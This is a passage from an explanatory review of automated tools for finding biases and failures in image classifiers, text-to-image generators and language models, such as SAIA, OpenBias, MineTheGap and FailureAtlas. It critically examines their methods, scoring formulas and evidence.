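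A difference between two sets of images doesn't prove that a model bases its predictions on that difference. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict patients' race from chest X-rays, then compared images it confidently labelled White with images it confidently labelled Asian. The "White" set had more medical devices and abnormalities, and the "Asian" set had more normal lungs. They conclude that the classifier relies on such cues and underdiagnoses Asian patients. But the comparison doesn't show that the classifier used the devices, which may just be more common among the patients it labelled White. It also can't show that the classifier underdiagnoses anyone, because the classifier predicts only race. Researchers could test whether it relies on the devices by removing them from the images and seeing whether its predictions change.

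A description of how two image generators differ should also say which prompts bring out the difference. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduces CompCon, a system that looks for a visual feature one generator produces more often than another, has GPT-4o describe the prompts that trigger it, and tests the description on newly written prompts. For example, the generator PixArt tended to add wet streets to bleak urban scenes when another generator did not. This difference appeared in 8% of the new prompts for CompCon's first description of the triggering prompts, and in 52% for its last. "Adds wet streets to prompts about sadness or desolation in a city" is specific enough to test, but whether it counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted.

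## An agent that designs its own experiments on a vision model: SAIA

Bias-to-Text and VisDiff work from images the developer already has. If every picture of a suit in a dataset shows a man in an office, comparing those pictures can't reveal whether a classifier responds to the man or to the office. An agent here is a language model or vision-language model that uses tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. It can generate pictures of a woman in an office and a man on a beach, then run the audited model on both. SAIA, the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent, investigates image classifiers and object detectors in this way. It builds on two earlier agents by an overlapping team at MIT.

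### The Automated Interpretability Agent and FIND

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions for language models to describe. Some functions do arithmetic, some change strings, and others imitate parts of a neural network. One returns a number near 1 for words about road transport and near 0 for other words. The Automated Interpretability Agent (AIA) has one tool, which runs the function on any input the agent chooses. GPT-4, acting as the agent, tried "car" (0.98), "airplane" (0.001), "bus" (0.98) and "boat" (0.0004), among other words, and correctly concluded that the function responds to ground vehicles.

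The functions most like a failing model are those with a defect in one part of their input range. One function names a country's capital but returns "undefined" for countries in Asia, so an agent that never tries an Asian country will miss the defect.

To score a description, a language model reads it alongside three examples and picks the one that fits, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. GPT-4's results depended heavily on whether it started with good examples.

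| Method, with GPT-4 | Functions that detect a concept | Functions that map one fact to another |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 56% | 78% |
| Ten given examples, no experiments | 89% | 74% |
| Ten given examples, then experiments | 89% | 92% |

Once the agent had the examples, experiments didn't improve its results for concepts, but they added 18 points for factual relations. Without examples, the agents often started with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, and that agents could miss small defects.

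GPT-4 could also collect the right data and still describe it incorrectly. In one run, it evaluated a numeric function at every whole number from −50 to 50. Most of the drop in the function's value occurred between inputs 5 and 8, but GPT-4 reported that it occurred between −6 and 0.

### MAIA: experiments with images

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to vision models. Its agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V to write short Python programs that combine several tools. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet pictures that produce the strongest response, generate pictures from text, edit pictures, and have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which doesn't know the current hypothesis, describe the results.

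MAIA's main task was to describe what a single neuron in a vision model responds to. On artificial neurons with known answers, human judges preferred MAIA's description to a human expert's in 53% of comparisons, and in 73% to that of MILAN, an earlier tool that describes the images that activate a neuron most, without running experiments. On real neurons, the advantage of experimenting was less consistent. In ResNet-152, images that matched MAIA's descriptions produced an average activation of 3.50, only slightly above the 3.37 for CLIP-Dissect, which also runs no experiments. In a different network, MAIA's lead was much larger (1.93 against 0.44).

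Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to repair a classifier that relied partly on image backgrounds to identify four dog breeds. A statistical method first selected the 50 most informative neurons. MAIA experimented on each and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to the dog whatever the background. A simple classifier trained on those 22 was 83.7% accurate when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original. Choosing neurons by MILAN's descriptions instead gave 78.6%. MAIA's search for biases in ImageNet classes was more exploratory and, by the researchers' account, found only broad categories of failure.

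MAIA still needed human supervision. Its editing tool sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture. MAIA could also settle on an explanation too early. In one case, it generated a single underwater picture that produced an unusually high activation and gave an overly specific description without testing alternatives.

### SAIA's experiments and self-test

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) added a test that an explanation must pass before the agent, SAIA, can stop early. SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can take six actions: run the audited model on an image, retrieve the highest-scoring real images, generate new images, edit existing ones, summarise what several images have in common, and display results in a notebook that it can consult throughout the run.

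SAIA proposes several hypotheses about which visual features raise or lower the score, writes code to test them, and revises them based on the results until it reaches a conclusion. Its instructions suggest looking at context, demographics, lighting, camera angle and spurious correlations, and give two sample answers, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on a beach. These samples gave SAIA useful hints, because the benchmark that Li and colleagues used to test it includes planted preferences for white objects and beach settings.

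The self-test then checks the conclusion. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for images that should score low. All 20 images should contain the object, but only the first ten should have the suspected attribute. An image generator produces them and the audited model scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives the images and scores, along with ten top-scoring real images, and starts another round. The prompt for the new round attributes the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make the agent more willing to reject it.

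Most runs end after two to four rounds. If a run reaches the limit of ten, SAIA returns the conclusion that best matched the model's behaviour. A ten-round run costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. At two to four rounds per class, auditing all 1,000 ImageNet classes one after another would take two to eight weeks.

### From "educational settings" to "child interaction"

In one run, SAIA concluded that a model relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. But in the self-test, some of the pictures SAIA expected to score high did not. The highest scores came from pictures of a child interacting with the bear, while classrooms without people scored only moderately, so SAIA made "child interaction" its next hypothesis.

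Pictures of classrooms often include children, so the first explanation was partly predictive even though it named the wrong feature. All four teddy-bear models in the benchmark depend on the age or gender of a person in the picture, and none depends on the setting. If this run used one of them, "child interaction" was closer but still inexact, because a model that responds to young people would do so whether or not they touch the bear.

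A poster by Li and colleagues shows a complete run for suits. SAIA first concluded that the model relied on corporate settings, but some office pictures scored low and some pictures taken elsewhere scored high. After further experiments, it proposed that the model relied on a man wearing the suit. In the next self-test, the example images with men scored 0.65 to 0.75, and those expected to score low scored 0.17 to 0.27. SAIA accepted this explanation and stopped.

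### Detectors with planted failures

The benchmark has 130 models, each with a planted dependence on a visual attribute. Each model combines two existing ones. The first, an object detector called Grounding DINO, gives a confidence score for the object. The second checks for the attribute, such as a beach behind a bird or a woman wearing an apron. If the object is present but the attribute is absent, the combined model lowers the score.

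The strength of the dependence is set by a number called $\alpha$, which the paper describes inconsistently. It calls $\alpha$ the factor that multiplies the score when the attribute is absent, but also states that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger dependence. Both can't be true, because multiplying by 0.9 would barely change the score. The poster gives the formula that fits the experiments. If $O(x)$ is the object detector's score for image $x$, the combined score is

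$$C(x)=\begin{cases}O(x) & \text{object and attribute present}\\(1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{object present, attribute absent}\\\text{a random value from 0 to 0.1} & \text{object absent.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, a bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would score only 0.08 elsewhere. With $\alpha=0.5$, it would score 0.4. The paper's appendix mostly agrees with this reading: accuracy falls slightly for small values of $\alpha$ and collapses for large ones. (One line of the appendix labels $\alpha=1$ "no discount", which appears to be a mistake.)

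These models make it possible to check SAIA's answer, but they are simpler than a trained classifier. Most depend strongly on one feature that a short phrase can describe, whereas a trained classifier may respond weakly to dozens of features, some of which may have no obvious name.

### Predictiveness scores and a judge

Li and colleagues evaluated each explanation with a predictiveness score. As in the self-test, they generated ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. They then used a threshold to label the audited model's actual scores as high or low. If $p_i$ is the predicted label for image $i$ and $m_i$ is the measured one,

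$$\text{predictiveness}=\frac{\text{number of images with } p_i=m_i}{20}.$$

An explanation that correctly predicts 16 of the 20 images therefore scores 0.8, and random guessing would average 0.5.

The average score rose fairly steadily from round to round for both $\alpha=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.5$, and approached the score of a correct description, though the researchers plotted the values without listing them. SAIA also did better than three alternatives: a MILAN-style method that made one pass over the top images, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA, and a group of ten such agents, from which the researchers took the most predictive explanation. The comparison with the group is the most informative because it suggests that SAIA's advantage comes from more than having several attempts.

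The rise over successive rounds is weaker evidence because the self-test and the final score both rely on a language model to turn the explanation into prompts and an image generator to turn the prompts into pictures. Suppose a detector favours men in suits, and the generator usually draws men in offices and women elsewhere. The explanation "corporate settings" could then pass the self-test and get a high predictiveness score while naming the wrong feature. The appendix lists DALL·E 3 as the generator for the evaluation, while the self-test uses Flux. Using different generators may reduce the problem, but they can share the same stereotypes.

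Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a worthless explanation will score well by chance. If such an explanation is equally likely to match or miss each image, it has about a 6% chance of matching at least 14 of the 20. With ten such explanations, the chance that at least one reaches that score is about 45%. SAIA keeps its best explanation when none passes the self-test, so a developer should score that explanation again on new images.

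In a separate comparison, GPT-4 received the known correct description and two candidates, one from SAIA and one from an alternative method, and chose the closer match. For the stronger dependence, it chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the alternative. This lead is modest, since 50% would mean no preference. The comparison doesn't show how often SAIA was right, because GPT-4 had to choose even if both descriptions were correct or both were wrong.

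SAIA's predictiveness was lower when the planted dependence went against a stereotype, as when an apron detector favoured men instead of women, but it still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors limit which hypotheses SAIA considers. The image generator may also contribute, because it almost always drew a man when SAIA requested "a person wearing a tie".

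### Models with two dependencies

Li and colleagues built ten more models to test combinations of attributes. Five gave a full score only if both attributes were present (AND), and five gave a full score if either was present (OR). For a bench detector with an original score of 0.8 and $\alpha=0.9$, the scores would be:

| Bench | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden, on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
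| Wooden, in a city | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal, on a beach | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal, in a city | 0.08 | 0.08 |

SAIA found both attributes in four of the five AND models (80%) and one of the five OR models (20%). The MAIA-style agent found both in none of the ten models. The difference on the AND models is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), but a difference of one success on the OR models is no evidence that SAIA is better.

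The table shows why OR models are hard to explain by changing one feature at a time. If SAIA starts with a wooden bench on a beach, changing only the material to metal or only the setting to a city has no effect. Each attribute appears irrelevant until both are missing. Li and colleagues suggest another reason, that SAIA may stop once it has found one attribute. For the wooden-or-beach model, SAIA reported a preference for "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so the description could predict some high scores without identifying either attribute.

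### What SAIA reported about CLIP and YOLOv8

The researchers also audited CLIP and YOLOv8, an object detector that they tested for use in self-driving cars. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours rear and 45-degree views of bikers.

The researchers then checked the explanations on real photographs with and without the reported attributes. This check is stronger evidence than the self-test because it doesn't depend on an image generator.

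| Model and object | Generated images, with / without attribute | Real images, with / without attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences are in the predicted direction, but the gaps for teachers and wine glasses are only 0.02 and 0.01 on real photographs. Without a measure of how much individual scores vary, it is unclear whether these gaps are meaningful. The pedestrian result is much stronger and could matter for safety. But photographs without crosswalks may also show people who are farther away or partly hidden, so a developer would need to compare pedestrians of similar size and visibility.

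SAIA's full descriptions are less precise than these short summaries. For pedestrians, it reported "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts", which combines a camera angle, a pose and a place. Images with all three might score higher because of only one of them. For teachers, it referred to "authority signals" in conventional classrooms, which would be hard to test without first defining those signals.

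Li and colleagues call the findings previously undocumented, but they don't compare them with earlier findings about the same objects. The general problem was already known, as their paper cites earlier research on classifiers that rely on backgrounds, but the particular combinations may be new. Whether the findings are failures depends on how the model is used. A laboratory is a reasonable clue that a person is a scientist, but a self-driving car also has to detect pedestrians away from crosswalks.

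### What an edited image can prove

SAIA's edits can change more than the intended feature, like the edit that made a face male but also removed its makeup. Suppose SAIA turns the bedroom around a teddy bear into a classroom, the editor also adds a child, and the score rises. If the editor added a child every time, repeating the edit on a hundred pictures wouldn't show which change raised the score.

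Generating two separate pictures makes this harder, because the bear, the lighting and the camera angle can all change too. Seo and colleagues found that edited images tend to preserve much of the original, while newly generated ones often lose its details. Editing is therefore usually the better way to test one feature, provided somebody checks what else changed.

To separate the effect of the child from that of the classroom, SAIA would need four versions of the same picture: a classroom with and without a child, and a bedroom with and without a child. If the child raises the score in both rooms and the classroom makes no difference, "child" is the better explanation. The self-test doesn't require this design. Its prompts vary other details so that they don't all shift the score in the same direction, but this works only if those details vary independently of the suspected attribute.

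In one test of how well SAIA handles faulty images, Li and colleagues replaced half of its image prompts with empty text, so that the generator produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and changed its approach or ignored the pictures. But an unrelated picture is easier to detect than an edit that makes a small extra change, so this result doesn't show that SAIA would detect the child in the classroom.

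A second experiment, closer to that problem, used a tie detector that favoured men. The researchers replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA found the detector's bias every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator produced mostly men, because SAIA could then learn less from the scores about the effect of gender.

### Newer methods and the value of autonomy

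*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for similar failures without an agent. It examines the connections inside a vision model to find features that strongly influence a class but rarely appear with it in a varied collection of images, and it reports examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. The method avoids errors from image generators but requires access to the model's internals, whereas SAIA needs only the model's scores.

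*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a separate model to generate questions about images that a vision-language model answers incorrectly, then sorts the failures into categories. Training rewards that separate model for finding errors, whereas SAIA relies on a general-purpose model's existing ability to plan experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label individual visual concepts, with a limit of 25 rounds.

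The most direct challenge to the value of such agents is *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which several of SAIA's creators co-wrote. The researchers built an agent to explain the roles of components inside language models. They compared it with a simpler system that gave the same language model, Claude Opus 4.1, a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass. Across six tasks from published research, the agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component but did about as well as the simpler system.

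The published explanations were not always a reliable standard. For example, earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but it attended most to that position in only 42% of 150 new examples. Claude had also apparently memorised the findings for at least one task and could infer others from superficial clues, so a correct answer didn't prove that the experiments had led to it.

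SAIA's planted models reduce the risk of memorised answers, but a language model could still guess that a suit detector favours men. The reversed models help distinguish guessing from discovery, because a guess based on the stereotype would be wrong. SAIA does better on the reversed models over successive rounds, which is some evidence that its experiments contribute to the answer. To measure that contribution, researchers could give the language model only the object's name, ask it to guess the dependence, and compare its accuracy with SAIA's.

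## Finding biases in image generators without a fixed list: OpenBias and MineTheGap

SAIA relied on image generators that have biases, and several newer systems audit the generators themselves. These systems need different evidence than tools that audit classifiers do, because a generated picture has no correct label. If the prompt is "a portrait of a hairdresser", the picture can reasonably show a woman or a man. A bias shows up only across many pictures, as a skew in something the prompt didn't specify. A failure description for a generator might be "draws women in nine out of ten pictures of hairdressers when the prompt doesn't mention gender".

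Earlier audits usually checked for bias in a fixed list of attributes, such as gender, age and race. Newer systems use language models or vision-language models to find biases that nobody listed beforehand.

### How OpenBias finds and scores a skew

*OpenBias* (2024) starts from ordinary captions, such as those in COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. A language model, Llama, reads each caption and proposes possible biases, each with a name, a set of classes and a question. For "a picture of a doctor", one proposal could be "person gender", with the classes "male" and "female" and the question "What is the gender of the doctor?" OpenBias drops a proposal if the caption already contains the answer, as "a large dog" does for size. It then merges biases that share at least 75% of their classes and drops any with fewer than 30 supporting captions. This minimum removes noise, but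 also biases that appear only with rare kinds of prompt.

The generator draws several images for each caption, and a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, answers the question for every image. If $p(c)$ is the share of images in class $c$ and $|C|$ is the number of classes, the score is

$$\text{score}=1+\frac{\sum_{c}p(c)\log p(c)}{\log|C|}.$$

The score is 0 if all classes are equally common and 1 if every image falls in the same class. For 20 pictures of hairdressers, 18 of women and 2 of men, it is

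$$1+\frac{0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1}{\log_2 2}=1-0.47=0.53,$$

and for ten women and ten men it is $1-1=0$. Small skews barely register: a 12-to-8 split scores 0.03 and a 15-to-5 split 0.19. A generator with no preference would still produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 about 4% of the time, so a long list of skews will include some that are due to chance.

The score also depends on which classes the language model lists. If it adds "non-binary" and no picture receives that label, the even split scores 0.37 instead of 0. LLaVA can answer "unknown", but OpenBias leaves those answers out of the calculation. If LLaVA answered "unknown" for 16 of the 20 pictures and labeled the other four as women, the score would be 1.

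OpenBias can calculate a score for one caption or for all the captions related to a bias. To score all the captions, it first averages the class shares across them, so opposite skews cancel out. For example, a generator that drew only women as nurses and only men as mechanics would score 0 for gender across the two prompts.

### How well OpenBias agrees with people and classifiers

OpenBias compares LLaVA's labels with those of FairFace, a classifier designed to work equally well on different groups of people. On images generated from COCO captions, the two agreed on 93% of gender labels, 72% of age labels and 56% of race labels. OpenBias's scores are therefore much better supported for gender than for race.

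In a user study, people looked at images generated from one caption, chose the most common class and rated the strength of the bias. Their ratings differed from OpenBias's scores by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. They agreed with OpenBias on the most common class only 67% of the time. The second result is more worrying, because a description that names the wrong class is false even if it gives the right strength.

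A supplement to *OpenBias* compares gender skews for 36 professions with figures from earlier research. It reports high agreement, with an average difference of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 is all one gender. But the two sets of figures have a correlation of only about 0.61. For cooks, OpenBias found an even split, while the earlier figure corresponds to 91% of one gender. Different prompts may explain some of these gaps.

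Beyond gender, age and race, OpenBias reported skews in laptop brands, the colour of trains and the type of bed, which was usually a double. All three versions of Stable Diffusion tested showed the skews illustrated in the paper. These findings are more specific than a general lack of variety, and a developer can check them by counting. But bed type was also among the highest-scoring biases when the researchers ran OpenBias on the real photographs in COCO, so the generator may have learned what bedrooms in photographs usually look like.

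Two related methods connect a bias to the wording of the prompt. *TIBET* (2024) proposes possible biases for each prompt and measures them with counterfactual prompts, which change one detail. In *GradBias*, D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2024) extend OpenBias by tracing the question-answering model's output back to individual words in the prompt. They found that a neutral word such as "kitchen" can influence the gender of the person in the picture. Tracing a bias to individual words describes it more precisely, but this method needs access to the generator's internals.

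### MineTheGap: searching for biased prompts

OpenBias can find only the biases that its captions bring out. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) also searches for prompts that bring out biases, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly keeps the best prompts and varies them.

Llama 3.1 first writes 15 short prompts. For each prompt, the generator draws 15 images, and Llama writes 15 variations that specify details the prompt left open, such as "a photo of a female doctor" or "a photo of a doctor in a busy emergency room". These variations represent the range of images a person might expect. MineTheGap selects the five prompts with the most biased images and has Llama write two related prompts from each, such as "a dentist in a clinic" from "a photo of a doctor". Five new prompts bring the total back to 15 for the next round.

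To score a prompt, MineTheGap calculates the CLIP similarity $S_{i,j}$ between every variation $i$ and every image $j$. It finds the best image for each variation and the best variation for each image, then looks at the weaker of these matches:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\tfrac12\big(Q\{\max_j S_{i,j}\}+Q\{\max_i S_{i,j}\}\big)}{\text{average of all } S_{i,j}}.$$

$Q$ selects a low value, in practice the fourth lowest of 15. Unlike OpenBias's score, a lower score here means more bias.

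Suppose there are two variations, "male doctor" and "female doctor", and two images. The similarity is 0.30 when a variation fits an image and 0.20 when it doesn't, and $Q$ selects the lowest value. If the images show a man and a woman, every best match is 0.30 and the score is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. If both show men, the best match for "female doctor" is 0.20, and the score falls to 0.25/0.25 = 1.0.

This example also shows a weakness in the score. If the two variations mean the same thing, the score is 1.0 whatever the images show, because no image can fit one variation better than the other. A prompt that leaves few details open can therefore look very biased. For the mined prompt "A lioness walking in tall grass", Llama's variations included "a thick stand of tall grass" and "a sea of tall grass", which would be hard for any set of images to cover separately.

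FLUX.1 Schnell always put a playing dog on grass, and when Cohen and colleagues restricted the search to people, it drew only men for a prompt about a scientist. The generators could usually draw the missing alternatives when prompted for them, so these biases are in what they draw by default. Prompts mined for one generator also tended to produce biased images from the others.

### How much better MineTheGap is than OpenBias

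Cohen and colleagues tested MineTheGap's score on pictures of people in 40 professions, checking whether the professions with the most biased pictures also had the most uneven gender balance in US employment statistics. The rank correlation was 0.72 for MineTheGap and 0.64 for OpenBias. With only 40 professions, this lead could be due to chance. It also depends on using CLIP, since MineTheGap's correlation fell to 0.63 and 0.62 when two similar models were used instead. The researchers supplied variations that combined gender and race for this test, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the score works when nobody specifies the kind of bias.

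A user study gives better support for the open-ended search. Participants saw the images for a mined prompt and for a random one, and chose the set that seemed less biased. A majority chose the mined prompt's images in only 4 of 40 comparisons. The difference between the two scores correlated with the participants' choices at 0.71, although the researchers' setting for $Q$ was the one that worked best on these same answers.

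Cohen and colleagues also ran OpenBias on 200 mined prompts, 50 from each of four generators, and it proposed only 19 distinct bias names. It missed the skew in pictures for "The person is holding a hot dog with onions on it" because its questions concerned the person's gender, age and activity, and the pictures showed no person. Llama's variations mentioned locations and a child, which the pictures also lacked.

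The examples are good evidence that a language model can generate the wrong questions when it is given only the caption. The count of 19 is weaker evidence, because OpenBias normally discards any bias with fewer than 30 supporting captions, a strict rule for a set of 200, and Cohen and colleagues don't report whether they relaxed it. MineTheGap doesn't name biases, so the researchers summarised its findings by having Gemini 3 sort them into 15 categories, of which settings were the most common.

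*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) also searches for prompts automatically. One intended use is to test whether a generator is still biased after developers have tried to correct it.

### AutoDebias: looking at the images first

Some biases can't be predicted from a caption, such as a generator drawing every dentist in a bandana. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman et al., 2025) therefore shows a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, both the prompt and the generated images before asking it to name biases. The model returns a list of suspected biases with alternatives, such as a surgical cap instead of a bandana.

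The test cases are failures planted by fine-tuning generators so that a pair of ordinary words triggers an unrelated feature. For example, "president" and "writing" together produce a bald man, and "runner" and "running" produce a Nike T-shirt. An attacker could use the same technique for hidden advertising.

AutoDebias detected the planted bias with a reported accuracy of 91.6% when given ten images and 68.1% when given three, averaged over five categories. OpenBias averaged 31.1%, but on only two of the five categories, because the researchers considered it unsuited to the others.

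This test does not measure false alarms. People selected the images so that all of them contained the target bias, and according to Gemini's instructions, the images "must contain biases". The benchmark includes no ordinary generators, so a system that reported a bias every time would not lose points. The paper's "accuracy" is closer to a detection rate. The paper also gives F1 scores, which normally take false alarms into account, but it doesn't define a false alarm. For hats and other headwear with five images, the accuracy is 83.3% and the F1 score is 90.8%, which is almost exactly the F1 score that a detection rate of 83.3% gives when false alarms are impossible.

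Outside the test, a filter is supposed to remove false alarms. AutoDebias keeps a suspected bias only if it appears in at least three images and

$$\frac{\text{images with the attribute}}{\text{all images}}-P_{\text{expected}}>0.6,$$

where $P_{\text{expected}}$ is how often the attribute ought to appear. Cai and colleagues don't explain how they set this probability, and the threshold causes a problem. If women ought to appear in half of all pictures of nurses, a generator that drew only women would reach 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and pass the filter.

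AutoDebias repairs the generator by fine-tuning it, using CLIP to discourage the biased feature and encourage the alternatives. The evaluation then used three vision-language models to measure how often the planted feature still appeared.

| Judge | Before repair | After AutoDebias | After a simpler CLIP-based repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 88.4% | 11.8% | 24.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 86.4% | 15.7% | 24.1% |
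| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 20.4% | 28.4% |

The drop is large, and AutoDebias scored higher than the simpler repair on a measure of image quality. Fedoras still appeared in 40% to 60% of the relevant pictures and cowboy hats in 40% to 49%, though the paper calls the remaining rates negligible. The judges also sometimes disagreed sharply. After another repair method, two found the planted racial bias in over 90% of pictures and Gemini found it in 1.7%, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

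### FailureAtlas: what a generator cannot draw

The other kind of failure is easier to define because the prompt is the standard for judging the image. If the prompt is "an oval cake" and the cake is round, the generator has failed. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches for such failures among 758 objects, each alone or with one or two of 437 attributes.

The generator draws 25 images for each combination, and a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, answers multiple-choice questions about what they show. A combination counts as an error slice if fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt. If "dog" fails, the search skips "jumping dog" and every other combination that includes "dog". The resulting descriptions are short and give the simplest version of each failure.

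| Prompt contains | Stable Diffusion 1.5, share failing | SDXL Turbo, share failing |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 21.3% of 758 | 12.0% of 758 |
| Object and one attribute | 84.1% of 134,816 | 72.0% of 150,170 |
| Object and two attributes | 44.0% of 303,893 | 37.3% of 889,487 |

SDXL Turbo is the better generator, but it had more error slices in total (439,942 against 247,430) because it failed less often on simple prompts, so the search skipped fewer of the complex ones. A raw count of failures is therefore a poor way to compare two generators.

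Individual failures are specific and easy to check. SDXL Turbo often failed to draw a recognisable screwdriver, and drew a paper aeroplane when the prompt specified a paper helicopter. A newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, tended to draw a red tomato when the prompt specified a pink one. In the last two cases, the generator replaced an unusual combination with a familiar one.

The total is less certain than the examples. Qwen2-VL agreed with people on 96% of objects but on only about 85% of attributes. These rates don't show whether it is too strict or too lenient. If most of the disagreements came from it rejecting correct pictures, even a perfect generator would score only slightly above the 80% cut-off on attributes.

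Chen and colleagues also compared Stable Diffusion 1.5's failures with a sample of a million items from its training data. The objects and attributes the model drew badly were rarer on average, which suggests that more training examples might help. But rarity can't explain every failure, because the model also failed on fairly common subjects such as badminton.

### The missing standard

For a skew, unlike a round cake, the prompt doesn't settle what should have appeared. Each system fills that gap with an assumption.

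| System | What counts as unbiased or correct |
|---|---|
| OpenBias | All the classes proposed by a language model are equally common |
| MineTheGap | The images cover the variations that a language model wrote |
| AutoDebias | No unrequested attribute appears much more often than an expected rate |
| FailureAtlas | At least 80% of answers about the images match the prompt |

The choice can reverse a result. OpenBias's score measures the distance between the generator's distribution $p$ and an even distribution $u$:

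$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{\log|C|}\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{u(c)}.$$

A developer could replace $u$ with any other reference. According to the employment statistics that Cohen and colleagues used, 92.4% of US hairdressers are women. With that as the reference, the 18-to-2 split scores 0.005 instead of 0.53, and an even split scores 0.92 instead of 0. A developer can test whether a generator draws women in 90% of its pictures of hairdressers without choosing a reference, but must state one to test whether the generator is biased towards women.

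Equal shares are a plausible goal for gender in pictures of professions, but much less plausible for the kinds of bias that open-ended systems also detect, such as types of bed or colours of train. MineTheGap doesn't require exact shares, but it can treat unimportant omissions as biases. For "a photo of a doctor", it flagged three generators for leaving out variations such as a patient or an emergency room, which few people would call a failure.

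Training data can serve as a reference too. OpenBias compared the faces generated by StyleGAN3 with the photographs it was trained on, and found that the generator exaggerated some skews, including those in race and hair length. This comparison shows the bias that the generator added, but it misses any bias already in the photographs because they are the baseline.

In *FairT2I*, Sakurai and Sato (2025) leave the choice to the developer, who can use equal shares, employment statistics or something in between. They warn that employment statistics reflect unequal access to education and jobs, so matching them is not necessarily fair.

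A repair also needs a target, and AutoDebias's training pushes the detected feature towards zero. One of its planted biases made nurses female. Qwen detected this bias in 85.2% of pictures before the repair and 8.5% after it. If the other pictures showed men, OpenBias's score would have risen from 0.40 to 0.58, because the repair would have replaced the skew towards women with a larger one towards men.

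Aiming for equal shares fails if the list of classes is wrong. Sakurai and Sato had a language model list the possible attributes for each prompt, then chose among them with equal probability. DeepSeek-V3 listed only one gender for 35 of 131 professions. When DeepSeek-V3 was used for the nurse prompt, at least 198 of the 210 pictures most closely resembled reference images of women, compared with at least 199 without correction.

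## Describing how two language models behave differently

A developer who has fine-tuned a language model, edited a few of its stored facts or built a new release wants to know what else changed, and can use the old version as the standard for comparison. Benchmarks give only part of the answer. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that people write benchmarks, so they can test only for risks that somebody has already thought of. Several tools instead give both models the same prompts, compare the answers and describe the differences in words.

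### VibeCheck and Report Cards

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, look for "vibes", which are scales such as "formal to friendly" on which two models' answers differ. GPT-4o reads prompts in batches of five, with both models' answers, and proposes the scales. Two other language models then judge new pairs of answers. For a prompt $p$ with answers $o_A$ and $o_B$, the score $\nu$ is 1 if model A's answer is higher on the scale, −1 if it is lower and 0 if neither is. The average over all prompts in a set $D$ measures how well the scale separates the models:

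$$\text{separability}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D}\nu(p,o_A,o_B).$$

If model A's answer is friendlier for 60% of prompts and less friendly for 20%, the separability is 0.4. On real user conversations, the scales were 80% accurate at predicting which model had written an answer, but only 61% accurate at predicting which answer the user preferred. Guessing would be 50% accurate in both cases.

Dunlap and colleagues also ran VibeCheck on GPT-3.5 and human answers that 200 people had already compared. It found most of the differences those people had listed, but missed that GPT may fabricate facts, which is probably the most useful item on the list for finding failures. The researchers suspect that a weakness in the proposer, itself a GPT model, caused the omission.

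*Report Cards* (Yang, Cui et al., 2024) describes one model at a time. A language model reads the evaluated model's answers on a subject and summarizes its strengths and weaknesses. To test whether the summaries are specific, another language model receives two models' summaries and their answers to a three-question quiz, then guesses which summary goes with which answers. Its accuracy was 62% to 75% on seven school and college subjects. Knowing only which model was stronger worked almost as well, since a simple rule that matched the better quiz to the model with the better overall score was 61% to 72% accurate.

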